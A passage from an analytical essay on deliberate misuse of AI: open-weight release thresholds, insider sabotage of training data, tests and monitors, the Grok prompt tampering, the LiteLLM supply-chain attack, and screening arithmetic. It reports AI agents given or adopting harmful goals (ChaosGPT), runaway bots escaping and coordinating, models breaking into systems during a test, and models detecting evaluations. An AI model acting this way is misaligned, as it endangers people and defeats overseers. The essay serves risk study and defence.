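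Some objections to open release are not about safety, and both sides have money at stake. Krywko quotes Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, who warned that if open-weight models won out, the result might be "full AI communism", which Ball called "a dystopian hellscape". OpenAI makes its money mainly from closed models, while Moonshot gains from letting other companies run K3 on computers Moonshot could not afford.

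### Whether release should depend on capability

Özcan and colleagues propose letting developers publish weaker models freely but imposing stricter conditions as models become more capable. In high-stakes fields, some weights might eventually go only to verified users. They object that each developer now decides alone whether its model is safe to publish, with no shared standard to meet.

Tse and colleagues offer a more detailed version, which is notable because Z.AI publishes some of the strongest open-weight models. They recommend that a developer judge a model by the most that a well-resourced attacker could get from it, rather than by how it behaves on release. A model belongs in their green zone, and is fit for full publication, only if the risk would stay broadly acceptable even if someone maliciously altered it. The developer would restrict access to a yellow-zone model or release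 it in stages, and would suspend the release of a red-zone model. The thresholds should be lower than for a closed model because no one can monitor or recall a published one. The thresholds also depend on how well society could cope with misuse, so the same model might be safe to publish later, when defences have improved.

GLM-5.3 is an example of staged release. Z.AI first had vetted security partners test the model, then offered wider access through an online service, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Staging gives defenders a head start and gives the developer a chance to change its mind. Once the weights are public, though, an attacker has the same file as if Z.AI had published it on the first day.

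Moonshot uses a relative rule instead. It does not want open-weight models to extend the frontier of hacking ability, and it says K3.1 Pro still trails closed models that have been public for at least three months. OpenAI reasoned partly the same way about gpt-oss. The rule is appealing because a model that adds nothing to what attackers can already get does no extra harm by being public.

If an open-weight model is less capable than closed models, that is weak evidence that it is safe, because a closed model with working safeguards does not give attackers the same help as an open-weight model without any. Comparing a new model only with other open-weight models can hide a gradual increase in danger. If each release were 3% more capable than the last, each would look harmless by comparison, yet capability would double after 24 releases. Tse et al. and Wallace et al. both warn about this and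 conclude that developers also have to consider the absolute level of danger.

Absolute thresholds also have problems. They depend on measuring capability, and models can increasingly detect when they are being tested. One company's restraint may achieve little if a rival publishes an equally capable model the next month. A threshold set too low would burden researchers, small firms and poorer countries to stop attacks that might never have happened.

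How much these difficulties matter depends on the type of harm. In software, defenders can use the same model as attackers and can often fix a flaw within weeks. The UK AI Security Institute found that the best open-weight models of mid-2026 were four to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking, and it treats that gap as time for defenders to prepare. A delay of a few months between closed and open release is therefore useful, and a relative rule like Moonshot's may be defensible if the gap, which was six to ten months for most of 2025, does not keep shrinking.

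Defences against a new disease take much longer to build and distribute than software patches, and they may have to reach billions of people. Delaying a model's release by a few months would therefore do little good if the model could help a novice create a pathogen capable of killing on a vast scale. The case for an absolute threshold is strongest for this risk, and a mistake would be hardest to correct. Publication cannot be reversed, whereas a developer that holds a model back can still publish it a year later, once it knows more.

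## Sabotage of training and oversight

Unlike someone who steals a model or strips out its refusals, a saboteur may never have a copy to misuse and relies on the developer to deploy the damaged system.

### Three pathways

Kallenborn and Ackerman distinguish three ways in which terrorists could end humanity or civilisation. In an existential attack, they cause the catastrophe themselves, for example by releasing an engineered disease or by tricking nuclear states into a war. In an existential spoiler, they sabotage a protection against some other danger, which then causes the catastrophe. Systemic harm occurs when an attack with smaller aims, as a side effect, leaves governments unwilling or unable to deal with a larger danger. After a terrorist attack with a modified microbe, for instance, governments might restrict research that could have stopped a later natural pandemic. A government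 might also remove the safeguards from its own AI to catch the attackers faster.

The table summarises how they compare the pathways, in what they present as a preliminary assessment.

| Pathway | Wish to end humanity | Capability | Dependence on circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential attack | Required | Extraordinary | Lower for an engineered disease, high for provoking a nuclear war |
| Existential spoiler | Required for some targets | Modest | High |
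| Systemic harm | Not required | Anything from low to high | High, but lower for the most capable attackers |

Capability can partly make up for bad timing. A crude assassination could start a war between great powers, but only if they were already close to one. A group that could detonate a nuclear weapon would depend less on timing.

The main example of a spoiler involves an asteroid on course to destroy the Earth. NASA prepares a mission to push it aside, and a terrorist group's sympathiser inside the agency sabotages the mission. If the delay lasts too long, the group has killed everyone without directly harming anyone. *Determining the True Extent of Terrorism's Existential Threat*, a shorter version of the argument published by the Irregular Warfare Initiative, describes the leader of a Los Angeles sect driving a truck bomb onto the launch pad. Only about half of the explosives go off,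 but the repairs would take three weeks, and the asteroid will arrive before then.

The sect leader needed very little skill but a lot of luck. The bombing would have been pointless if a second rocket had been ready at another site, or if it had happened on a different date. In 2022 astronomers found an asteroid between one and two kilometres wide, large enough to destroy humanity, but they do not expect it to cross the Earth's orbit for centuries. Wrecking an asteroid mission might have no effect today but be fatal in 2300.

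A spoiler also doesn't have to want extinction. Kallenborn and Ackerman suggest that radical environmentalists might sabotage a project to cool the climate because they think it harms nature. Nationalists might wreck a peace deal between two nuclear powers because they hate its terms. There are therefore more possible spoilers than people who want to kill everyone, although anyone who sabotages a mission to deflect an asteroid almost certainly wants it to hit.

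### From asteroids to AI

Kallenborn and Ackerman list removing the safeguards around a superintelligent AI as another possible spoiler. It would take more technical understanding than bombing a summit, but they doubt that the skills would be unusual in many terrorist organisations, or even among lone actors. This seems to overestimate outsiders. A frontier developer's training systems are private, complicated and always changing, so an outsider with the right general skills would still not know what to alter. An insider would know, and Kallenborn and Ackerman themselves think that a well-placed insider is the most plausible way to turn an asteroid defence system against the Earth.

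In the interview *Assessing The Risks of Existential Terrorism and AI* (Stone, 2023), Ackerman called spoilers "much more plausible" than attempts to cause existential harm directly. He added that they work only if the existential danger has already appeared on its own.

Timing may be less important to someone sabotaging AI than to someone sabotaging an asteroid defence mission. The mission may matter for only a few days, and a saboteur who misses them has failed. Oversight of AI is continuous, and a fault planted during training might go unnoticed until the model is in wide use. But developers replace their models every few months, so a fault may disappear with the model that carries it.

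### What a saboteur could corrupt

An oversight pipeline has several parts, and damage to each would leave the developer with a different false belief.

| Part | What it is for | What the developer would wrongly believe |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Giving the model its knowledge and habits | The model learned only what we meant to teach it |
| Human ratings | Showing the model which answers people judge good and safe | The model's habits reflect the judgement of careful reviewers |
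| Tests | Measuring dangerous abilities and bad behaviour before release | The model is too weak or too well behaved to need stricter safeguards |
| Monitors | Spotting misuse or misbehaviour once the model is in use | Nobody is misusing the model, since no alarm has sounded |
| Deployment settings | Fixing the model's standing instructions, filters and access limits | The model that the public uses is the one that passed the tests |

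In published experiments, researchers have found that small amounts of corrupted training data can plant hidden behaviour in a model. The developer may have to retrain the model to be sure of removing this behaviour, because it is in the weights, whereas a bad setting can be corrected in minutes once someone knows about it. Corrupted tests and monitors don't themselves make a model more dangerous, but they keep the developer from learning that it is dangerous, so a saboteur who attacks them is relying on some other source of harm.

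A configuration error can last a long time even when nobody is hiding it, as one at Anthropic did for eleven months. That error accidentally disabled both a filter and its logs. If a saboteur did the same on purpose, the developer would find it just as hard to detect.

### The changes to Grok

The best-known unauthorised change at an AI developer involved Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Early on 14 May 2025, someone altered the standing instructions Grok follows when replying to people on X. For a few hours, Grok kept bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa. One such reply went to a baseball podcast that had asked about a player's statistics, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025).

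xAI said that the change had directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic, against company policy. In a statement that Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes, the company admitted that its "existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented". It promised extra checks so that employees could not change the instructions without review, but, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* points out, it did not say what had happened to the staff involved. The Decoder (2025) reports that xAI had given the same explanation, an unauthorised modification, for an incident in February. The company has since published Grok's instructions, which lets outsiders look for changes.

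All of this rests on xAI's own account. If it is accurate, the company had a review rule and someone bypassed it, three months after an earlier unauthorised change should have prompted a fix. The case is weaker evidence about whether sabotage could stay hidden. Users noticed within hours because Grok raised the subject in unrelated conversations, and xAI only had to restore the old instructions. Far fewer users would have seen a change that affected only a few unusual conversations.

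### What other industries know about insiders

The anthrax letters of 2001 are a more serious warning if, as the FBI concluded, Bruce Ivins sent them, because his job was to defend the country against anthrax. In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, Bunn and Sagan (2014) report that the letters infected at least 22 people and contaminated 35 postal facilities. They agree that the best evidence points to Ivins, and think he mainly wanted to renew national interest in the anthrax threat. He had worked on an anthrax vaccine, earned patent fees from it and hoped to impress a colleague. If they are right about his motive, he may not have meant to kill anyone.

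If that is right, an employer who screened staff for sympathy with terrorists would have found nothing wrong. Their study describes a similar case at the Ignalina nuclear power plant in Lithuania, where an employee named Oleg Savchuk allegedly put a virus into the control computers to draw attention to poor security and earn a reward. An AI researcher convinced that a company's monitors were inadequate might be tempted to prove it the same way, and could create a real vulnerability while trying to prevent a catastrophe.

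Bunn and Sagan collected failures from intelligence agencies, armies, banks, casinos and drug manufacturers to teach nuclear managers what to avoid. Insiders carried out or helped with every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. Yet organisations that see their staff as a carefully chosen elite tend to assume the problem exists only elsewhere. After a violent crackdown on Sikh separatists in 1984, the Indian prime minister, Indira Gandhi, refused to move Sikh bodyguards to the outer edge of her compound because she thought it would damage her reputation as a secular leader. Two of them assassinated her that October.

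People who work on security are especially well placed to defeat it. Robert Hanssen, who spied for Moscow while working in FBI counterintelligence, searched the bureau's database for his own name to see whether anyone suspected him. The equivalent at an AI company would be an engineer who helps run the monitors and therefore knows what they miss.

People can also undermine a test without wanting a disaster. At Y-12, a nuclear weapons site in Tennessee, the company that supplied the guards told them up to three weeks ahead which buildings mock attackers would target. Some guards reportedly disabled the sensors that would have recorded them as shot. The company earned top scores and $2.2 million in bonuses. Its managers presumably wanted the money, not a uranium theft, but the scores no longer measured whether the guards could prevent one. People who prepare an AI model for safety tests face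 a similar temptation when they know what the tests contain and want the model released.

The study covers only cases where controls failed, so it can't show how often they succeed. None of the insiders in it is known to have wanted to end humanity. It is good evidence about how trusted people get past controls, but only weak evidence about how many would do so to cause mass death.

### Tampering through shared software

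An outsider can sometimes gain an insider's powers by corrupting software that a developer trusts. In this kind of attack, called a supply-chain attack, the victims install the attacker's code themselves along with a product they were expecting.

In October 2026 attackers did this to LiteLLM, a free tool that many AI developers use to connect their programs to models. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that in May the company accidentally published a file containing a master key. It noticed and removed the file but never cancelled the key. Five months later an attacker used the key to take control of the project's code and issued a version of LiteLLM that stole passwords and other credentials. The altered version was available for about two hours, and users downloaded it about 49,000 times. Within about four and a half hours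 of publishing it, the attacker was trying stolen logins for Amazon's cloud service to see which AI models those logins could reach.

Arghire (2026), in *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack*, reports that the attackers used stolen access tokens both to submit the malicious release and to approve it. The project's approval step offered no protection because the same attackers could do both.

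LiteLLM had already been breached that year. TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data* described an earlier breach in August, which involved more than 2,500 organisations. Attackers got in through a corrupted security scanner, a tool people ran to find dangerous software, which had given away users' cloud keys. The same month, Amazon blamed a North Korean group for a surge in attacks on free software packages (Udinmwen, 2026, *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage*). Amazon also warned that generative AI was changing what malicious packages look like.

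The LiteLLM attackers seem to have wanted credentials and access to models, and no public evidence suggests that they altered any model's training or tests. The number of downloads overstates the number of victims, since one company's automated systems may fetch the same package many times. Still, the attacks show that outsiders can get code onto many AI developers' machines in an afternoon. Using that access to plant a specific hidden fault in a chosen frontier model would be much harder, because the attacker would have to understand the developer's pipeline and avoid notice for weeks or months.

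### Whether sabotage would be enough

Sabotage leads to catastrophe only if the saboteur plants a fault, every other check misses it, and the faulty system can cause a catastrophe.

The second condition gives the developer a large advantage if the checks are independent. Suppose an insider has a 50% chance of planting a fault, and each of three independent checks has a 10% chance of missing it. The fault survives once in 2,000 attempts. If the insider also controls two of the checks, it survives once in 20. These figures are invented, but they show why a saboteur with broad access is much more dangerous than an equally skilled one with narrow access.

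The third condition depends on what AI systems can do. Current models can't destroy humanity unaided, so a saboteur who disabled a closed model's refusals or monitors would still need someone else to use it to develop a weapon and to do the laboratory work. Like theft, sabotage for this purpose makes sense only while closed models are much more capable than open-weight ones.

The asteroid comparison would fit much better for an AI that would cause a catastrophe on its own unless oversight restrained it. The danger would already exist, and the saboteur would only have to remove the protection. Researchers disagree about whether anyone will build such a system. If someone does, the argument that spoilers depend on rare circumstances would be much weaker, because the dangerous circumstances would last as long as the system ran.

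### Controls and their limits

Most of the remedies are older than modern AI. *Common Sense Guide to Prevention and Detection of Insider Threats* (Cappelli, Moore and Shimeall, 2005) advised employers to separate duties, log and audit what staff do on their computers, take extra care with system administrators, and give people only the access that their work requires (least privilege).

Under separated duties at an AI company, the people who train a model would not also run its safety tests or decide whether it passed. Two-person approval would require a second employee to agree before anyone changed the training data, monitors or standing instructions. Records of data origin would list who supplied each batch of training material and who altered it, so the developer could trace and remove everything from a source that turned out to be bad. Independent testers would choose their own questions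 and lose nothing if the model failed.

Each of these can fail. In 2004 thieves took £26 million from the Northern Bank in Belfast, whose vault opened only if two managers worked together. The thieves had held both managers' families hostage, according to Bunn and Sagan. Insiders can also conspire with each other. Groups of insiders committed about 10% of the crimes in one database of thefts from guarded facilities, yet none of the nuclear security experts in one survey rated such a group as a highly credible threat. Seals and records can also mislead people who trust them without checking. Researchers examined 120 types of seal designed to reveal tampering and found that every type could fail in ways the usual inspections would miss. A record of where data came from shows only what someone entered, and even a trustworthy source can supply bad data.

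The controls also slow work down. A second approval takes up another person's time, and outside tests can delay a release while competitors move ahead. A company with a handful of engineers may have too few people to separate the duties. When rules get in the way of work, staff find ways around them. Bunn and Sagan describe a Russian nuclear institute that switched off its more sensitive radiation detector every Thursday because work in the next building kept triggering it, so every employee knew which day a theft would be easier. At Y-12 in 2012, a new alarm system produced ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the guards stopped checking them. An 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through four fences and hammered on the wall of a building that stored weapons-grade uranium.

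This is a reason to put the strictest controls on the few steps where one person could do lasting damage, and to drop rules that achieve little. The expense is easier to justify because the same controls also catch honest mistakes. The Irregular Warfare Initiative article makes this point about backup systems, which also help when a part is missing or someone makes an error. A second person reviewing filter settings might have caught Anthropic's configuration error within days.

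### Dissent and suspicion

Kallenborn and Ackerman suggest that organisations protecting humanity from catastrophe should look for insiders who show extreme misanthropy. There are often warning signs. In a study of computer sabotage that Bunn and Sagan cite, 97% of the saboteurs had already worried their colleagues or supervisors. Sharif Mobley worked at five American nuclear plants before Yemeni authorities arrested him in 2010 over alleged links to al-Qaeda. At the plants, he called non-Muslim colleagues "infidels" and talked of a coming holy war, but none of his fellow union members seems to have reported it.

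The 97% figure does not measure how many harmless employees worry their colleagues in the same way. Suppose a company of 5,000 people has one saboteur, and 5% of the others behave oddly enough to cause concern. An investigation of everyone who caused concern would probably include the saboteur, along with about 250 innocent people. At an AI company, many of those 250 might have complained that a model was unsafe.

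Wrong suspicions can do serious harm. US prosecutors charged Wen Ho Lee, a scientist at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory, with stealing weapons designs to share with China. They never proved it in court, and the judge apologised to Lee for his treatment. Suspicion can also produce the behaviour it is meant to prevent. In the same study of computer sabotage, 92% of the attacks followed a bad experience at work, such as a dismissal, a demotion or a dispute with the employer. A company that punishes critics gives some of them a grievance and discourages the rest from reporting faults.

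Bunn and Sagan recommend that managers reward people who find weaknesses and offer ways to complain that lead to visible action. An employee who argues in a meeting that the safety tests are worthless is helping with oversight, even if the argument is wrong or rude. Secretly altering the tests undermines oversight, however good the motive. Approval rules and logs can catch secret changes without anyone having to judge the employee's opinions, provided the rules and logs also cover senior managers.

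## Deliberately reckless release

Unlike a saboteur, who has to keep a fault hidden, someone who wants to run a capable AI system without any safeguards can do so openly, often with an open-weight model, and may not consider it harmful.

### Three states of mind

Some people who deliberately release an AI system without safeguards want a disaster and see AI as a way to cause one. Others want something else, such as money, and do not care about the danger. The rest are curious and release a system to see what happens.

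These actors differ in what deters them. The threat of prison won't stop a person who hopes to die along with everyone else, so the authorities have to catch that person in time or keep the means out of reach. People who are indifferent to the danger still care about their own money and freedom, so the prospect of a lawsuit may stop them. Curious people may stop once they understand that the danger is real, and they are also the most likely to tell others what they are planning.

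The motive has much less effect on the outcome. An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser. It works from the same instructions whether the person who typed them was sincere or joking. A curious operator might switch the agent off when it starts doing damage, while someone who wants damage would restart it after every failure. But switching it off achieves little if the agent has copied itself to other machines or strangers have downloaded it.

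### ChaosGPT

In April 2023 an anonymous programmer gave an AI agent called ChaosGPT the goal of destroying humanity. ChaosGPT was a modified version of Auto-GPT, a free program that lets a language model divide a goal into smaller tasks and work through them. Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’* reports that its other goals included global dominance and immortality, and that the programmer set it to run until it succeeded. According to Futurism, the agent could browse the web, run code, read and write files, and communicate with other agents.

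A video of about 25 minutes shows ChaosGPT searching the web for the most destructive weapons and finding an article about the Tsar Bomba, a nuclear device that the Soviet Union tested in 1961. It asked a second agent to help with its research. The second agent replied that it was focused only on peace, and ChaosGPT failed to persuade it otherwise. When Vice published its story, ChaosGPT's only effect on the world had been two posts to a Twitter account with 19 followers. A second video showed it trying to attract more followers so that it could manipulate them. Vice's *AI Tasked With ‘Destroying Humanity’* concluded that there was not much to fear from such tools at the time.

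Nobody knows what the programmer wanted. Publishing the attempt on YouTube suggests they wanted an audience, which fits curiosity or mischief better than a wish for everyone to die. The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI* reports that the agent used GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's official service. OpenAI could therefore have closed the account, a risk a serious attacker would have tried to avoid.

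Refusal training did not stop ChaosGPT's model from accepting the goal, although a second agent refused to help. The public was safe mainly because ChaosGPT was weak. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2* judged that the agent lacked the intelligence and the means to use dangerous weapons.

### What agents can do now

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures an agent's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the agent completes in half its attempts. GPT-3.5 had a time horizon of about 36 seconds. In February 2026, the best public model that METR had measured, Claude Opus 4.6, had a time horizon of about 14.5 hours. That is more than a thousandfold increase, though the comparison is rough because the two figures come from different versions of METR's set of tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment,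 Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that public models were still improving quickly and were becoming harder to measure.

An agent with a time horizon of 14.5 hours cannot necessarily do everything a person could do in that time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that most of the test tasks involve software, have clear instructions and can be scored automatically, and that agents do worse on messier work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the results useful when models had to design new tests of AI.

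Destroying humanity is an extremely messy task, with no clear instructions or automatic score, and much of the work is physical. An agent with that goal would still almost certainly fail today, but it could do real damage in the attempt, because current agents can break into computer networks, while ChaosGPT could only search and post.

There is no well-documented case since ChaosGPT of someone releasing an agent in order to kill everyone. Later hostile agents have had more ordinary aims. *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* (Fadilpašić, October 2026) describes a malicious agent that looked for poorly protected language models to hijack. It also recruited other agents to mine cryptocurrency, whereas ChaosGPT had failed to recruit any. Its operators apparently wanted money and did not care whose machines they used.

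Some agents have escaped without anyone releasing them. ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026) reports that runaway bots reached the internet that summer and, in at least one case, coordinated with each other there. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test in July, and no one had told them to harm humanity.

### People who would welcome replacement by AI

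Some prominent technologists have said they would accept or even welcome AI replacing humanity. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec looked ahead without regret to a world in which humanity has been "usurped by its own artificial progeny". Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, which trains software through rewards, wrote in 2023 that people should "prepare for, but not fear, the inevitable succession from humanity to AI". Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017) recounts a party argument in which Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, called digital life the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. A 2022 statement of effective accelerationism, an online movement that wants faster technological progress, declared "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life".

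None of these statements is a plan to kill anyone. Moravec and Sutton were mainly making forecasts, and a person can think something is inevitable without acting to bring it about. Parents expect their children to outlive them without wishing to die sooner, and Moravec's title suggests that comparison. Page's view is known only from someone who disagreed with it.

None of them is publicly known to have released a dangerous system in order to replace humanity. Sutton has spent decades on learning algorithms and Page helped build one of the largest AI developers, but thousands of people who do not share their views do the same kind of work. As with antinatalism, the opinion is a very poor sign of dangerous intent. It might still affect a decision when the evidence about a powerful system's safety is mixed, because someone who thinks an AI successor would be a good outcome has less reason to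 hold the system back.

### Error and terror

If such a person released a system expecting good results and it killed people, Torres would call this error. Torres uses "terror" only for catastrophes that someone intended, though error can be just as destructive.

Torres relies mainly on evidence from biology to argue that far more people could cause a catastrophe by accident than would cause one on purpose. Staff have made serious mistakes even in closely regulated government laboratories. For example, a laboratory at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention accidentally contaminated a fairly harmless flu sample with a deadly strain of bird flu. Torres expects more accidents if millions of hobbyists acquire similar equipment. People who want a catastrophe could also cause one by mistake, as when a doomsday cult accidentally releases a pathogen while preparing for its chosen day.

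This is a claim about the number of people, and the balance of risk also depends on how likely each person is to cause a catastrophe. Suppose a million people run powerful agents without safeguards, and one of them wants a catastrophe while 1,000 are dangerously careless. If the deliberate attempt is 100 times as likely to succeed as each careless one, accidents still account for ten times as much of the risk. If it is 10,000 times as likely to succeed, the deliberate attempt accounts for ten times as much as all the accidents together. (These figures are invented.)

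When a laboratory already stores a dangerous microbe, a single mistake may be enough to release it, so accidents could well be a greater risk than deliberate attacks. An AI agent that only gives advice is different, because a person would still have to buy materials, do months of laboratory work and release the weapon, all of which take intent. Carelessness with AI would become a greater danger than deliberate attacks if agents could carry out a catastrophe without human help.

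### The unilateralist's curse

A group can also act recklessly when each member is fairly careful. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider several people or organisations that can each take some action alone. All of them want what is best for everyone, but each has to estimate whether the action would do more good than harm. The most optimistic of them decides for the whole group, because the action happens if even one goes ahead.

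Suppose that several developers have similar models, all too dangerous to publish, and each developer has a 16% chance of wrongly concluding that publication would be beneficial. If *p* is that chance and *N* is the number of developers, the probability that at least one publishes is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>.

| Number of developers | Chance that at least one publishes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
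| 4 | 50% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 20 | 97% |

The 16% comes from an example in the paper, in which the true harm is as large as the typical error in estimating it. The calculation assumes that developers make their mistakes independently, but real developers read much of the same research and may share blind spots. If they always made the same mistakes, the chance would stay at 16% however many developers there were. For a real group, the chance is probably between 16% and the calculated figure.

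A historical example is Thomas Austin, who brought European rabbits to Australia in 1859 for hunting and "a touch of home". Many others could have done the same but had not. The rabbits multiplied and ruined large areas of farmland.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position share their evidence, hold a vote or defer to an existing institution. If they cannot communicate, each can consider what being the only one in favour would imply, and require a larger expected benefit before acting. In one version of their model, a group of four does best if each member acts only when the estimated benefit is at least as large as the typical error in such estimates.

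One objection is that progress has often depended on people who ignored the majority. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, which exposed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought leaking them would be wrong. Bostrom and colleagues concede that it is "not at all clear" that following their principle would have improved history. A reply essay, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, emphasises this concession.

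The objection is a good reason to protect an employee who reveals that a company has hidden a failed safety test. It is less convincing as a defense of releasing a dangerous model, because the benefits of past rule-breaking are weak evidence about an irreversible action that could kill vast numbers of people.

The Center for AI Safety called ChaosGPT an example of the unilateralist's curse, since only one person has to ask a dangerous AI to cause harm. The arithmetic is the same if *p* is the chance that a person acts for any reason. But in the original model everyone means well, and the remedies depend on that. Evidence and votes may restrain an optimist, and perhaps someone who is only curious, but probably not a person who wants a disaster and already knows that others would vote against it.

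### Governments in a hurry

Governments may remove safeguards out of fear. Kallenborn and Ackerman imagine a state that responds to a major terrorist attack by using a superintelligent AI to hunt down the group responsible. The state hastily removes the safeguards on the AI's capabilities, and the AI becomes a threat to humanity. This could happen even if the terrorists didn't want it and knew nothing about AI.

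No such AI exists, but a milder version of this scenario could happen with current agents. A security agency might let an agent break into suspects' computers without a person approving each target. Some loosening of the rules would be reasonable, since an analyst investigating a bomb plot needs a model that will discuss bombs. Dropping human review is more dangerous, because the reviewer might be the only person who would notice that the agent had gone beyond its task.

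Ordinary deterrence would do little here, because a government has little to fear from its own police, and officials would expect more blame for a second attack than for a danger nobody has yet seen. Kallenborn and Ackerman point out that the United States justified torture and the invasions of Iraq and Afghanistan as ways to prevent another 11 September, and ask what a state might do if it thought humanity's survival was at stake. These cases show that fear can lead governments to abandon limits on how they treat other people. They are weaker evidence that governments would abandon limits that also protect themselves, unless they failed to recognise the danger.

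Such changes may also outlast the emergency. Kallenborn and Ackerman warn that authoritarian leaders could later exploit mass surveillance that a government adopted out of genuine concern for security. Similarly, an agency that found its AI faster without human review might be slow to reinstate it.

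## What defences follow from rare but real intent

If very few people would use AI to cause mass death, trying to find them before they act will be unreliable. The developer of a closed model can look for them by reading what its users ask, but nearly all of those users would be harmless, so even an excellent test would mostly flag the wrong people.

### Screening everyone

Suppose a developer has a billion users, of whom 100 are dangerous, and a test that flags 99% of the dangerous users and 0.1% of the others. The test would catch 99 dangerous users but also flag about a million harmless ones, so roughly one alert in 10,000 would be right. If each alert took an hour to investigate, checking them all would take about 550 people a full year.

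More generally, the share of alerts that are right is

*bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*),

where *b* is the share of users who are dangerous, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate. Here *b* is one in ten million. Raising *d* to 100% would add one correct alert to a million wrong ones. Lowering *f* helps far more, but half the alerts would be right only if *f* fell to about one in ten million, which is 10,000 times lower than the assumed rate. Manifestos and opinion polls are such uncertain guides to intent that no test based on what people say is likely to come close.

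The figure of 100 could be wrong too. The earlier rough estimate, that between one person in 20 million and one in 17,000 has omnicidal intent, implies between 50 and 59,000 such people among a billion users. At the upper end, about one alert in 18 would be right, but most of the people correctly flagged would have no plan or ability to act on their wish, and the developer would be reporting them to the police for their views alone.

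### Making alerts worth following up

A developer can do much better by testing only the people who ask for dangerous capabilities. Most users never ask for detailed help with laboratory work on viruses. Suppose 100,000 of the billion users do ask, including 80 of the 100 dangerous ones. The same test would then flag 79 dangerous people and about 100 harmless ones.

That is too optimistic, because scientists who study viruses ask many of the questions an attacker would ask. If the test wrongly flagged 5% of them, it would produce about 5,000 false alerts. A second signal from a different source could remove most of those. This might be a DNA supplier's report of a suspicious order, or an employer's statement that it has never heard of the supposed employee. The last row of the table shows the result if, among people the test has already flagged, the second signal picks out 80% of the dangerous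 ones and 1% of the harmless ones.

| Who is tested | Dangerous people flagged | Harmless people flagged | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All one billion users | 99 | 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100,000 users who ask for sensitive help | 79 | 100 | 44% |
| The same users, with a 5% false-alarm rate | 79 | 5,000 | 1 in 64 |
| The same users, with a second signal as well | 63 | 50 | 56% |

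Investigators can examine 113 cases properly. They can start with a phone call to a laboratory instead of a raid, and many innocent explanations are easy to confirm. In the 2018 Cologne case, German police had two signals of this kind, a man's online purchases and a hotline call about him.

The narrower search misses 37 of the 100 dangerous people. Twenty never asked the model for anything sensitive, and 17 got past one of the tests. Other defences have to deal with them.

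### Restricting the most dangerous capabilities

RAND's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* (August 2026) recommends defence in depth, which means using several separate protections so that the failure of one does not lead to disaster. According to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), the paper proposes nine measures to manage access to dangerous information, keep attackers from getting materials, detect signs of misuse early, and deter people from trying. The measures cover attackers ranging from individuals to state-backed groups. Steph Guerra, the lead author, told Axios that AI's abilities in biology are advancing very fast but that "luckily most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed".

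Under tiered access, a developer gives everyone a model with strict safeguards and gives the riskiest capabilities only to users who have shown a legitimate need. In November 2026 Anthropic released the same underlying model under two names. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic had taken a similar approach in August, when it announced that Claude had designed proteins that bind to 14 chosen targets, an important step in developing drugs. Axios reported that the company was keeping protein design and other research biology out of general access in its most capable model.

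This makes screening easier, because the developer only has to check whether a few thousand applicants are who they claim to be, rather than find 100 dangerous people among a billion. It also addresses the weakness Tech Against Terrorism found in its pilot benchmark, because a company can check beforehand whether someone who claims to be a researcher really is one.

A tier of AI access reserved for professionals will admit some dangerous ones. Bruce Ivins, who the FBI concluded had sent the anthrax letters, would have passed any check on his employer and qualifications. In Righetti's model of bioterrorism, people with biology doctorates account for most of the expected attacks today, but they gain the least from AI. In his scenario, AI doubles the share of them who could make a virus, and increases the share of other science and engineering graduates who could do so elevenfold. Tiered access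 therefore withholds help mainly from the people whose abilities it would increase most.

It also withholds help from many people who would use it well. A self-taught programmer, a small company or a scientist at a little-known university may struggle to prove a legitimate need. Guerra wants similar tiers for the biological data most open to misuse, much of which academic laboratories now publish freely. This could slow research, since scientists often make discoveries with data that others collected for another purpose. To offset this, Guerra proposes pairing the restrictions with large public projects to produce data for curing diseases, so that legitimate scientists would gain more than they lost.

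### Identity checks, monitoring and the police

Identity checks connect an account to a real person. They stop someone from opening a new account right away after the developer closes their old one, and they give investigators a name. They do not reveal intent, and a person with no criminal record passes them easily.

Expense used to be a strong argument against checks on users. DNA suppliers, who face a similar task, have to look at a customer's publications, employer and presence on sanctions lists. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a guide from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, cites a study in which AI cut the cost of checking a customer from $14.04 to $1.18 without loss of accuracy. If checking an AI user cost the same, a developer would pay more than a billion dollars to check a billion users, but only $118,000 to check the 100,000 who wanted sensitive help.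 Checking everyone would also take anonymity away from people with good reasons to want it, such as dissidents and abused spouses.

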